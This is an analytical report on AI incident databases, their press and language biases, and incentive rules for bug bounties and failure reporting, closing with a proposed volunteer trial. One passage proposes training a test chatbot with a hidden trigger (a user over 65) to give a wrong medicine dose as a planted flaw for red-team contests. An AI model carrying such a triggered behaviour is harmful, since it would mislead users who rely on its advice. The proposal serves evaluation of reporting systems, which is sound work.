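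*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into a collection of 9,001 incidents. It compared 1,901 of these with the investor filings required of companies listed in the United States. The companies had reported only 33 of the specific incidents (1.7%), although they had mentioned the general type of risk in about half of the cases.

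This comparison is weak evidence of concealment. Companies must tell investors only about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading chatbot answer hardly matters to a company as large as Alphabet, Google's owner. All 1,901 incidents were already public, so the comparison can't show how many failures companies noticed and kept quiet about.

### What reaches the press

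Several studies have counted what the press-based collections contain. The table combines figures from Agarwal and Nene, Richards and colleagues, and Allmendinger and colleagues.

| Collection and date | What they counted | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, May 2024 | Reports by outlet | The Guardian 143, The Verge 95, The New York Times 94 |
| AI Incident Database, May 2024 | Incidents by deployer | Tesla 6%, Facebook 6%, Google 4% |
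| AI Incident Database, March 2025 | Incidents involving 16 big technology brands | 35% |
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | Incidents by country | US 46.9%, UK 6.5%, China 5.9% |
| AIAAIC, May 2024 | Incidents by sector | Media, entertainment, sport and arts 21.3%, automotive 9.5%, politics 8.3% |
| All three collections, September 2026 | Incidents matched to US-listed companies | Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft 76% in total |

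The five companies' matched incidents make up about 16% of all 9,001 incidents, well below the 76% figure, because most of the incidents involved no US-listed company.

None of these figures proves that the collections are skewed, because big American companies run many of the most widely used AI systems and should appear often even in a perfect record. Language is a clearer problem. Richards and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database's reports came almost exclusively from English-language media. The database does draw on a wider range of outlets than the top three suggest, since Paeth and colleagues counted about 1,200 websites among its sources.

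*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) gathered about 43,000 news articles about AI, which give a rough idea of what the collections might be missing. Of these articles, 42.9% were American, 11.6% Indian and 11.3% British. The American share is close to AIAAIC's 46.9%, but India accounted for only 2.3% of AIAAIC's incidents. The comparison is crude because most articles about AI do not describe a failure, and an Indian newspaper may be writing about an American chatbot. Still, it suggests that contributors may not have submitted some Indian stories, which a reward could help bring in.

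The type of harm also affects whether it becomes news. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media and prompts a public statement from the company. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few people speak English. In their example, no single victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem.

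Harms to children show the same pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 child-related incidents from the three collections and warned that they favour sudden, alarming events that come to lawyers' attention. When a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there may be no single event to report. Journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies had described every incident, so none of the accounts was a child's own.

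Harms to society are hard to record even when the press covers them. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, so the editors had to record a harm to society without an identifiable victim.

### What contributors choose to submit

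By mid-2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors said they submit stories they happen to come across, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Others set up keyword alerts, search for incidents, or use AI and translation tools to find stories in other languages. The lead editor is credited with more than half of the total, so one person's searches strongly influence what the database contains.

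A few people's interests can create an apparent pattern in reported AI failures. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents in which police used ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspected that police incidents might be prominent partly because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports.

The number of reports attached to an incident is also a poor measure of how much attention the press gave it. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

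The OECD monitor avoids this filter because software selects its stories from a news feed. Mengesha and colleagues compared how many cases each collection had of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm among American users, or failing to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, while the AI Incident Database had 2 and 12.

Most of the extra OECD entries were duplicates or stories about the problem in general. The OECD software groups articles only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a lawsuit months after a death can produce another entry. After removing the duplicates and general stories, the researchers were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025, compared with two and six in the AI Incident Database. On this topic, the OECD's automatic collection therefore had many more entries but fewer individual cases. These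 numbers are too small to show which collection is generally more complete, and both collections depend on what the press covers.

### Comparing the databases with other records

A better test is to compare a database with a record that does not depend on the press. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must report every collision to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.

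The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, so one explained only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database also included incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human driver was supervising. Even so, its monthly counts were almost useless for judging whether collisions in California were rising or falling.

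A complete list of failures can be misleading too if nobody knows how much people use the system. Mengesha and colleagues report that the US road safety regulator recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars' total mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

No regulator counts harmful conversations with chatbots, so for the question about self-harm the researchers combined OpenAI's figures with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots.

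| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | about half |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Entries per million bad responses | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 times |

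The estimates are probably too high. OpenAI measured how often its models responded badly in deliberately difficult conversations, and the researchers applied those rates to all conversations about self-harm, on every company's chatbots. But even if the true number for 2025 were 100 times lower, the database would have had 12 entries for 40,000 bad responses.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when years are compared. That is correct, but their own figures suggest that this bias changed. A bad response was 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry in 2025 as in 2024, perhaps because lawsuits had drawn journalists' attention to the subject. Counting only individual cases, it was still 1.8 times as likely. The database therefore showed a sixfold increase in the problem, although it had become about half as common per conversation.

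### Whether rewards make the skew worse

Searches found no study that tests whether rewards change the mix of AI failures in a press-based database. There are plausible arguments in both directions.

Ranking people by total reports probably adds to the skew towards prominent English-language outlets, because their stories are the quickest to find. Paid players at DEF CON also heavily favoured some tasks over others, though they were testing chatbots rather than collecting news.

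Ranking contributors by how many new incidents they submit could partly correct the skew. Famous cases earn no points once someone has submitted them, so ambitious contributors have to look elsewhere. Suppose the international press covers 100 incidents a year and local newspapers cover another 400. If the database already has 90 of the first group and 20 of the second, 10 internationally reported incidents and 380 local ones are left to find. Whether contributors look for the local ones depends on how hard they are to find and read. The ranking still wouldn't help with incidents that no newspaper covers, such as the million worrying conversations that only OpenAI could count.

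A prize for the most shocking or absurd AI failure would be worse than either ranking, because an ordinary failure could never win. It would also attract fakes. Suppose people submit 10,000 genuine screenshots of chatbot errors and 10 fakes. Only one in 1,000 of the genuine screenshots is shocking enough for the shortlist, but all the fakes are, because people made them to shock. The shortlist then contains 10 genuine screenshots and 10 fakes, even though fakes were only about 0.1% of submissions. The organiser would therefore need to check the most striking entries most carefully.

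Birdwatchers have a similar incentive to concentrate on the unusual. eBird, a database run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, ranks people by how many species they have recorded. Recording a rare gull for the first time raises a birdwatcher's total, but recording another sparrow doesn't. eBird also asks people whether each checklist includes every species they could identify. If 200 complete checklists from a park contain no sparrows, sparrows are probably scarce there. If the lists were incomplete, people might have seen sparrows and not bothered to write them down.

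AI incident databases have no equivalent of a complete checklist, because nobody reports the times a system worked. Volunteers could create one by recording every medical question they asked a chatbot for a month, including those it answered well. If they asked 3,000 questions and got 60 dangerous answers, the failure rate for that group would be 2%. If they reported only the 60 dangerous answers, readers couldn't tell whether those came from 600 questions or 600,000.

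### When striking cases deserve priority

A database that over-represents fatal crashes may still direct attention to the right problem, because a death is much worse than a minor harm. In the opening example, crashes are 1% of events but 55% of entries. If one fatal crash is as bad as 120 minor chatbot harms, the 10 crashes are as bad as 1,200 of them. There were 1,000 chatbot harms, so crashes also account for 55% of the total harm. Most people would presumably consider a death worse than 120 minor harms, in which case the database gives crashes too little weight.

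The argument works only where more severe failures get more press coverage, and often they don't. The AI Incident Database includes a fake advert that used the actor Tom Hanks's face. A biased credit-scoring model could do far more damage to thousands of people without ever appearing in an English-language newspaper.

Striking cases can also prompt action that statistics might not. In 2023, fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, spread among students. The police had no images to examine, but parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach students about AI misuse, and people called for new laws. Richards and colleagues found that incidents like this, where nobody could identify who had made or used the AI system, produced some of the strongest demands for legislation. A lawmaker could reasonably act on the Westfield case without knowing how common such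 images were, but would need to know that to decide how much money to spend on the problem.

Reporting bias matters least when someone only needs to know that a failure is possible. One well-documented case is enough for a developer to add a test to a checklist. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) treats reported incidents as reasonable material for testing lists of AI risks, despite this bias. Including 40 Tesla crashes instead of 10 does little harm to such a list, but the list could miss a type of failure that nobody has reported.

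Individual records can also be informative when the totals are not. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that a knowledgeable reader could tell from only a few well-documented incidents in the AI Incident Database when Waymo and Cruise brought self-driving cars to California and when Cruise left. These events changed how many such cars were on the road.

Skewed reporting matters most when people use incident counts to compare companies, measure trends or decide which problem is most common. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk and severity, warns users to treat its trends as indicative because voluntary reporting inevitably creates some sampling bias. Such warnings are easily lost. In 2026, an informal post on the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four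 days later, a Guardian headline said a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

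## Rules that reward quality

Leaderboards, badges and bounties usually carry no penalty for a wrong report. An organiser can change that by restricting who may report, penalising mistakes or giving credit for different kinds of work. Every such rule also turns away some people with something useful to report.

### Getting reporters to check their own findings

Suppose a scanning tool gives a researcher 100 possible flaws, of which 20 are real. The company pays for 20 whether the researcher sends in all 100 or first spends a week weeding out the false ones. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models this problem and proves that researchers who care only about money and time will do no checking.

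The company could accept reports only from people with an accurate record. To reach 50% accuracy, this researcher would have to check 75 of the 100 findings, which would confirm about 15 and rule out about 60. That would leave 40 findings to report, 20 of them real flaws. To reach 74%, the researcher would have to check about 91.

Alternatively, the company could raise its bounties but deduct, say, $10 for each invalid report. Each unchecked finding has an 80% chance of being false, so checking it saves the researcher $8 on average. The researcher will check a finding when doing so takes less than $8 worth of time, and send in the rest unchecked.

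Laszka and colleagues used invented but plausible numbers to estimate how much each rule would improve the company's net benefit from its bounty.

| Rule | If everyone checks efficiently | If some people check much less efficiently |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on the number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best when checkers differ in efficiency, because efficient ones can check a lot and inefficient ones a little, while a minimum accuracy holds everyone to the same standard. A limit on numbers is risky because setting it slightly wrong can leave the company worse off than having no rule.

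These results come from a model in which checks are always accurate, which is optimistic for a chatbot failure that appears once in 20 attempts. When the bounty was too low, none of the rules helped, and strict versions could drive researchers away. An incident database that pays nothing should therefore be cautious about copying these rules.

### Access by track record

HackerOne gives 7 points for a valid report and deducts 5 for one it marks "not applicable" and 10 for spam, according to HackerOne's *Reputation*. A researcher's Signal is their average points per report, excluding duplicates and merely informative reports, according to HackerOne's *Signal and Impact*. Each client can set a minimum Signal, based on the past year.

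If a researcher's invalid reports are all "not applicable" and a share p of the total is valid, then

Signal = 7p − 5(1 − p) = 12p − 5

A minimum Signal of 0, the usual default, requires 42% of reports to be valid. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* recommends that new programmes start with a minimum of 1, which requires 50% to be valid.

People below the minimum get three trial reports, shared among all the programmes they don't qualify for. One valid report restores all three, but someone who uses them up without success has to wait 90 days. A beginner whose reports are valid 20% of the time has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row.

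Requiring a track record can work well because a few people send many of the bad reports. When HackerOne introduced the minimum, 28% of reports were invalid and 10% of hackers had sent half of those, according to its *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. If these hackers had sent nothing valid, blocking them would have cut the invalid share to about 16%.

The evidence that minimums achieved this is weak. Laszka and colleagues credit HackerOne's minimums and limits with reducing invalid reports from 54% to around 25%. But the share had already fallen to 28% when HackerOne announced the minimums, so earlier measures must have caused most of the drop.

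Other platforms slow people down instead of excluding them. According to Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit*, the platform limits researchers to six reports a week if fewer than half of their recent reports were accurate, and lets new accounts have only one report awaiting review at a time. Intigriti's *Submission limits (open submissions)* sets out a similar scale, from two open reports for newcomers to no limit for people whose reports are at least 80% valid. A cap on open reports suits an overloaded team because nobody can submit reports faster than the team checks them.

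All these limits fail if people can start again with a new account. Bugcrowd found researchers using several accounts to avoid penalties, so in 2026 it began requiring proof of identity for its managed bounties. It also bans accounts that send 10 or more invalid reports. Taken literally, that rule would ban a researcher with 10 invalid reports and 200 good ones, as well as one whose reports were all invalid.

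Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, began requiring a Signal of 1 after receiving more than 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, more than its security team could handle, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). New researchers could still report at first, but from February 19 the project stopped accepting their reports through HackerOne and told them to contact the team on Slack, a chat service.

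Reports kept rising despite the minimum. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which hosts Node.js, counted 65 in March, compared with an average of about 15 a month over the two years ending that month. AI scanning tools had spread over that time, so the increase might have been larger without the minimum. According to the foundation's previous quarterly update, most of the reports described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, and many were duplicates. OpenJS Foundation (2026) suspected that the reporters were using similar tools. Requiring a track record does not prevent such duplicates, because respected researchers can submit the same scanner results as everyone else.

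For AI failures, the biggest drawback of these rules is losing people who have only one thing to report. A patient who receives dangerous advice from a chatbot has no track record, and an employee who needs anonymity may not be willing to prove their identity.

### Refundable deposits

A deposit makes a bad report expensive even for someone with no reputation to lose. If the organiser takes a deposit D, and keeps it for a share f of rejected reports, the earlier entry condition p × R > c (chance of acceptance times reward exceeds cost of writing) becomes

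p × R > c + (1 − p) × f × D

The table shows the minimum chance of acceptance at which a $500 bounty is worth pursuing, with and without a $100 deposit.

| Reporter | Cost of writing | Rejected reports that lose the deposit | Minimum chance, no deposit | Minimum chance, with deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends machine-written guesses | $0.50 | 90% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Writes honest reports, lenient refunds | $50 | 5% | 10% | 11% |
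| Writes honest reports, no refunds for mistakes | $50 | 100% | 10% | 25% |

If reporters get their deposit back for honest mistakes, the deposit stops most machine-written guesses and hardly affects honest reporters. This only works if checkers can tell honest mistakes from guesses, which takes some of the time the deposit is meant to save. Without refunds for mistakes, checkers only have to decide whether a report is valid, but honest people must be much more confident before they report.

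Laszka and colleagues discussed a similar proposal in 2016, in which testers would pay for the processing of their reports. They wrote that nobody used it because it would prevent many hackers from reporting. Several bounty sites for cryptocurrency software now charge people to report. Cantina lets each client set a deposit, such as $100, and returns it for honest mistakes but not for spam, deliberately exaggerated severity or AI-generated submissions (*Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives the full list). Code4rena requires $25 in a digital currency, which the reporter loses if the report is invalid (*Bounties*). The cryptocurrency network Ethereum charges a small nonrefundable fee.

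None of these three rule pages includes report numbers from before and after the charge, so the case for deposits rests mainly on reasoning. Cantina's rule on AI-generated submissions seems hard to defend now that AI tools find so many real flaws. It could penalise someone who found a flaw unaided but used a language model to write the report in English.

Bram Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, argues that a deposit of around $100 would greatly reduce the number of low-quality reports, and that anyone who makes an earnest mistake should get it back. He warns that fraudsters could set up sham bounties just to collect deposits. One reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would remove the organiser's incentive to reject good reports.

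Even a fully refundable deposit excludes people who can't spare the money while they wait, however certain they are of the flaw. A deposit is also a problem for first-time reporters, who have little idea how likely a checker is to accept their report. Code4rena's reporters also need a digital wallet holding enough of a second currency to pay the transaction fee, which would deter most people outside the cryptocurrency world.

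Deposits make even less sense for a database that doesn't pay its contributors. Suppose a volunteer gets $30 worth of satisfaction from submitting a report that takes $20 worth of effort. A $25 deposit, lost on rejection, would deter them unless they thought there was at least a 60% chance that the editors would accept the report.

### Scoring value and deducting for mistakes

A leaderboard can award points based on a report's value to users. In the ten-hour example, the quick reports would then earn 20 points and the investigated ones 40, so an ambitious volunteer would choose to investigate.

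Rewarding quality is difficult because somebody has to judge each report's value. HackerOne uses the size of the bounty, adding between 10 and 50 points depending on how it compares with the programme's average. Sherlock, which tests cryptocurrency software, gave points only for medium- and high-severity flaws in its contests, according to its *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest*. These scores discourage trivial reports but also direct attention away from minor, common failures.

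An incident database could give points for facts its editors need, such as the date of the first harm or the developer's name, so that it doesn't have to judge severity. It could give extra points for sources in under-represented languages. Editors can check these details fairly quickly, but contributors might neglect whatever the score leaves out.

Deducting points for invalid reports discourages guessing. Under HackerOne's basic points, a report raises the sender's total on average only if it has at least a 42% chance of being valid. On a leaderboard that only counts accepted reports, any chance above zero is enough. The deduction does least to discourage unlikely reports that could earn a large bounty, because the 50-point bonus for such a bounty lowers the minimum chance to 8%.

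Deducting points can also silence honest people. A checker may be unable to reproduce a rare chatbot failure, so a reporter who wants to protect their points would keep quiet about a real one. HackerOne reduces this problem by deducting nothing for merely informative reports. It also deducts nothing when people withdraw their own invalid reports, which gives them a reason to do so before anyone else spends time checking. AI projects could similarly deduct points only for reports that are clearly false and give zero points for those a checker could not reproduce.

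### Random audits

An organiser can accept most reports after a quick look and fully investigate a random sample. If a quick look takes 5 minutes and an investigation another 30, looking at 100 reports and investigating 10 of them takes about 13 hours. Investigating all 100 would take 50 hours, even without the quick look.

The penalty for inventing a report has to be large enough to make up for the low chance of getting caught. If an accepted report earns 1 point and the organiser audits 10% of reports, someone who invents reports loses points on average only if the penalty is more than 9 points. Newcomers may have no points to lose, so the organiser would need to audit them more often or limit how many reports they can submit.

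In spot checks at DEF CON in 2024, McGregor and colleagues found several submissions whose arguments did not match the contest's record of the model's answers. In a commercial programme, they would have barred the people who submitted them.

A random audit also measures precision, the share of accepted reports that are true. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen reports prove false, probably between about 6% and 15% of all accepted reports are false. An organiser who investigates only suspicious reports cannot make this estimate. But because an audit checks only a sample, some false reports will remain public, and they could seriously harm a person or small company they accuse.

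### Credit for confirming or improving a report

Sharing credit can make reporters less hurried. In the earlier example of a race to be first, a fuller report had to pay at least 37% more to justify a three-day delay. That figure falls to about 19% if a second reporter who adds important details receives 40% of the payment.

HackerOne gives 2 points for a duplicate report if the first report was not yet public or resolved, but deducts 5 if the first report was already public. This rewards people who found the same flaw independently and penalises those who failed to look it up. HackerOne also gives 2 points for retesting a flaw. According to CodeHawks' *What is a finding?*, when several people report the same flaw in a CodeHawks contest, judges choose the best write-up and its author receives 1.4 times the usual share.

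Confirmation is especially useful for AI failures that happen only some of the time. If one person reports a bad answer, and another asks the same question 50 times and gets three more, the developer has a rough failure rate. That makes it worthwhile to pay the second person, even though they didn't discover the failure.

Friends might confirm each other's reports. HackerOne gives every collaborator the full points for a valid report, so two friends could list each other on every report and both climb the rankings. They would have to split any bounty, so the trick is more useful for gaining status than money. An organiser could reduce this risk by choosing at random who confirms each report.

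### Planting a known flaw

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that a company add a flaw to its software and offer a prize for finding it. If a real flaw has a 50% chance of existing, and a lone searcher has a 50% chance of finding it if it does, a $100 prize is worth only $25 to that searcher on average. A planted flaw certainly exists and can be easy to find, so the same prize can be worth $100. The prize attracts more searchers, who may also find the real flaw.

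Their numerical example, with its units converted to dollars, has two researchers, each with a private search cost between $0 and $10,000. The real flaw has the 50% chances above. Finding it is worth $20,000 to the company, which can promise at most $5,000 in prizes.

| | No planted flaw | One planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a researcher will search | $1,212 | $2,222 |
| Chance that each researcher searches | 12% | 22% |
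| Chance of finding the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Company's average gain after paying prizes | $882 | $1,111 |

The company gets the higher gain by offering about $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for an easy planted one. (Gersbach and colleagues give a different split, $2,857 and $2,143, but by their own equations that split attracts slightly too many searchers and yields about $1,088.) A second planted flaw would add nothing, because the company does best by putting all the extra prize money on the easiest one. If the company could promise more than about $9,400, it would not need a planted flaw, because the prize for the real one alone would attract enough people.

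The model assumes that anyone who searches has a chance of finding every flaw. In practice, someone might look only for the easy one, collect $1,600 and leave. Planting a flaw therefore works best when people must explore the parts of the system the company cares about to find it.

Participants also need proof that the planted flaw existed, especially if nobody found it. The company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the altered code before the search starts. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but when the company later publishes the code, anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint. Gersbach and colleagues also suggest giving priority to reports from people who found the planted flaw, because they have shown they can find a real flaw.

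The organiser of an AI contest could train a test copy of a chatbot to give the wrong maximum dose of an invented medicine whenever the user mentions being over 65. Judges would know the trigger and the correct answer, so they could check a report in a minute. The organiser would have to make sure the training had not affected answers about real medicines, and keep the altered model away from the public.

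Planting several failures would also give a rough measure of coverage. If contestants found 12 out of 20, they might have found about 60% of the real failures, provided the planted ones were equally hard to find.

Harming someone to test a reporting system would be unethical, and a planted fake news story could mislead readers and spread to other databases. Editors could instead wait a month before publishing 20 genuine incidents and count how many of them contributors reported independently. This would test coverage but would not attract more people to search, and it would delay information that readers might need.

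### Paying reporters when they agree

Organisers can check reports of planted failures against a known answer. For cases where they cannot check the truth, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. This method pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose Ana and Ben separately test a chatbot. The organiser thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a common flaw. Each tester has an 80% chance of seeing a failure if the flaw exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance that Ben sees a failure is therefore 72% if Ana sees one and 23% if she doesn't.

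The organiser treats Ana's report as a forecast of Ben's and pays her

$10 × (1 − (forecast − result)²)

The forecast is 0.72 if she reports a failure and 0.23 if she doesn't. The result is 1 if Ben reports a failure and 0 if he doesn't.

| Ana's payment | Ben reports a failure | Ben reports no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports a failure | $9.23 | $4.78 |
| Ana reports no failure | $4.03 | $9.48 |

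If Ana has seen a failure and Ben is honest, she earns $7.99 on average by saying so and $5.54 by denying it. Honesty also pays better if she has seen no failure. The organiser never has to find out whether the chatbot failed.

But suppose Ana speaks a dialect that makes the chatbot fail, and she knows that Ben doesn't. Ben will almost certainly report no failure, so Ana, the only witness, earns $4.78 for reporting the failure and $9.48 for denying it. An organiser who knew how rare the failure was could correct the forecasts, but Ben's report would then be about equally predictable whatever Ana had seen, so her payment would hardly depend on her honesty.

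Ana and Ben could also agree to always report no failure. Each would then earn $9.48 every time, compared with an average of about $8.13 for honest reports. Peer prediction is therefore a poor way to collect reports of new AI failures. It is more suitable where many people judge the same material, as when volunteers rate the severity of published incidents.

### Choosing rules for each kind of project

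Deposits and strict minimums would probably drive too many good volunteers away from the AI Incident Database and similar collections. A limit on unreviewed submissions from newcomers would protect the editors while still letting anyone report an incident. Points for supplying missing facts and adding to existing records would encourage more careful work, and random audits would show whether it was accurate.

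A developer is better able to check reports, so it can apply stricter rules to people who want money. It could limit how many reports each person can have open based on their track record, pay according to impact, and deduct points for clearly false claims. Ordinary users need a separate channel that requires no track record or deposit, because they see failures that professional researchers may never look for. If the developer still receives too many invented claims, it could try a small deposit with lenient refunds, but only in the paid channel.

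Track records help little in a two-day contest because most participants won't have time to build one. But the organiser controls the model, so they can plant failures, record every answer and automatically reject some invalid claims. Points for variety would discourage repeated versions of the same attack. A public list of accepted reports and a capped payment for single examples, as in the two-tier bounty at DEF CON, would help beginners learn what the judges want.

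### A trial for an incident database

An incident database could test these rules by randomly assigning them to new volunteers. It might recruit 1,440 people, divide them into 48 groups of 30 and give each group one of three treatments for 12 weeks:

- private thanks, with no public score
- a ranking by number of accepted reports
- a ranking by points for new incidents and missing facts, with deductions for clearly false reports

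The database would randomly assign whole groups to treatments, 16 to each, because a ranking needs competitors. Each group would see only its own ranking, and its submissions would stay hidden from other groups until the end. Otherwise, one group's reports could leave fewer incidents for another group to find.

Before the trial, paid researchers would use court records, regulators' files and local newspapers in several languages to list 300 documented incidents missing from the database.

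| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of submissions that editors accept without knowing which treatment the sender received |
| Coverage | Share of the 300 listed incidents that each group reports |
| Representativeness | Difference between the languages, countries and types of harm in accepted reports and those in the list |

If half of the listed incidents came from non-English sources but only 10% of a group's accepted reports did, the language gap would be 40 percentage points. The list would contain only documented incidents, so the trial could not show whether rewards uncover unknown ones.

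For a comparison of two shares, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of reports needed for each treatment is

7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall in precision from 50% to 40% would take about 384 reports per treatment if the reports were independent. But reports from the same person tend to be similar in quality. If each active volunteer sends five, with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed rises by 80% to about 690. If a third of the 480 volunteers in each treatment send five reports, the database will receive 800 per treatment.

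If coverage typically varies by about 6 percentage points between groups with the same treatment, 16 groups per treatment would be enough to detect a 6-point difference between treatments. These figures are rough, and a pilot with a few groups would show whether the assumptions are realistic.

Analysts should count everyone they recruited, including people who never send a report, because a ranking may affect who takes part as well as what they submit. They should also record how much editor time each treatment uses and keep counting reports for several weeks after the rankings end, in case volunteers stop reporting.

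The main obstacle to the trial is the amount of work involved. The AI Incident Database's 123 named contributors are far too few, so it would need to recruit volunteers through universities or other organisations. Editors would need about 1,200 hours to check 2,400 submissions at 30 minutes each. Dropping the ranking by number of reports would reduce the requirement to about 800 hours of checking and 960 volunteers, but the trial would no longer test the kind of leaderboard the database already has.
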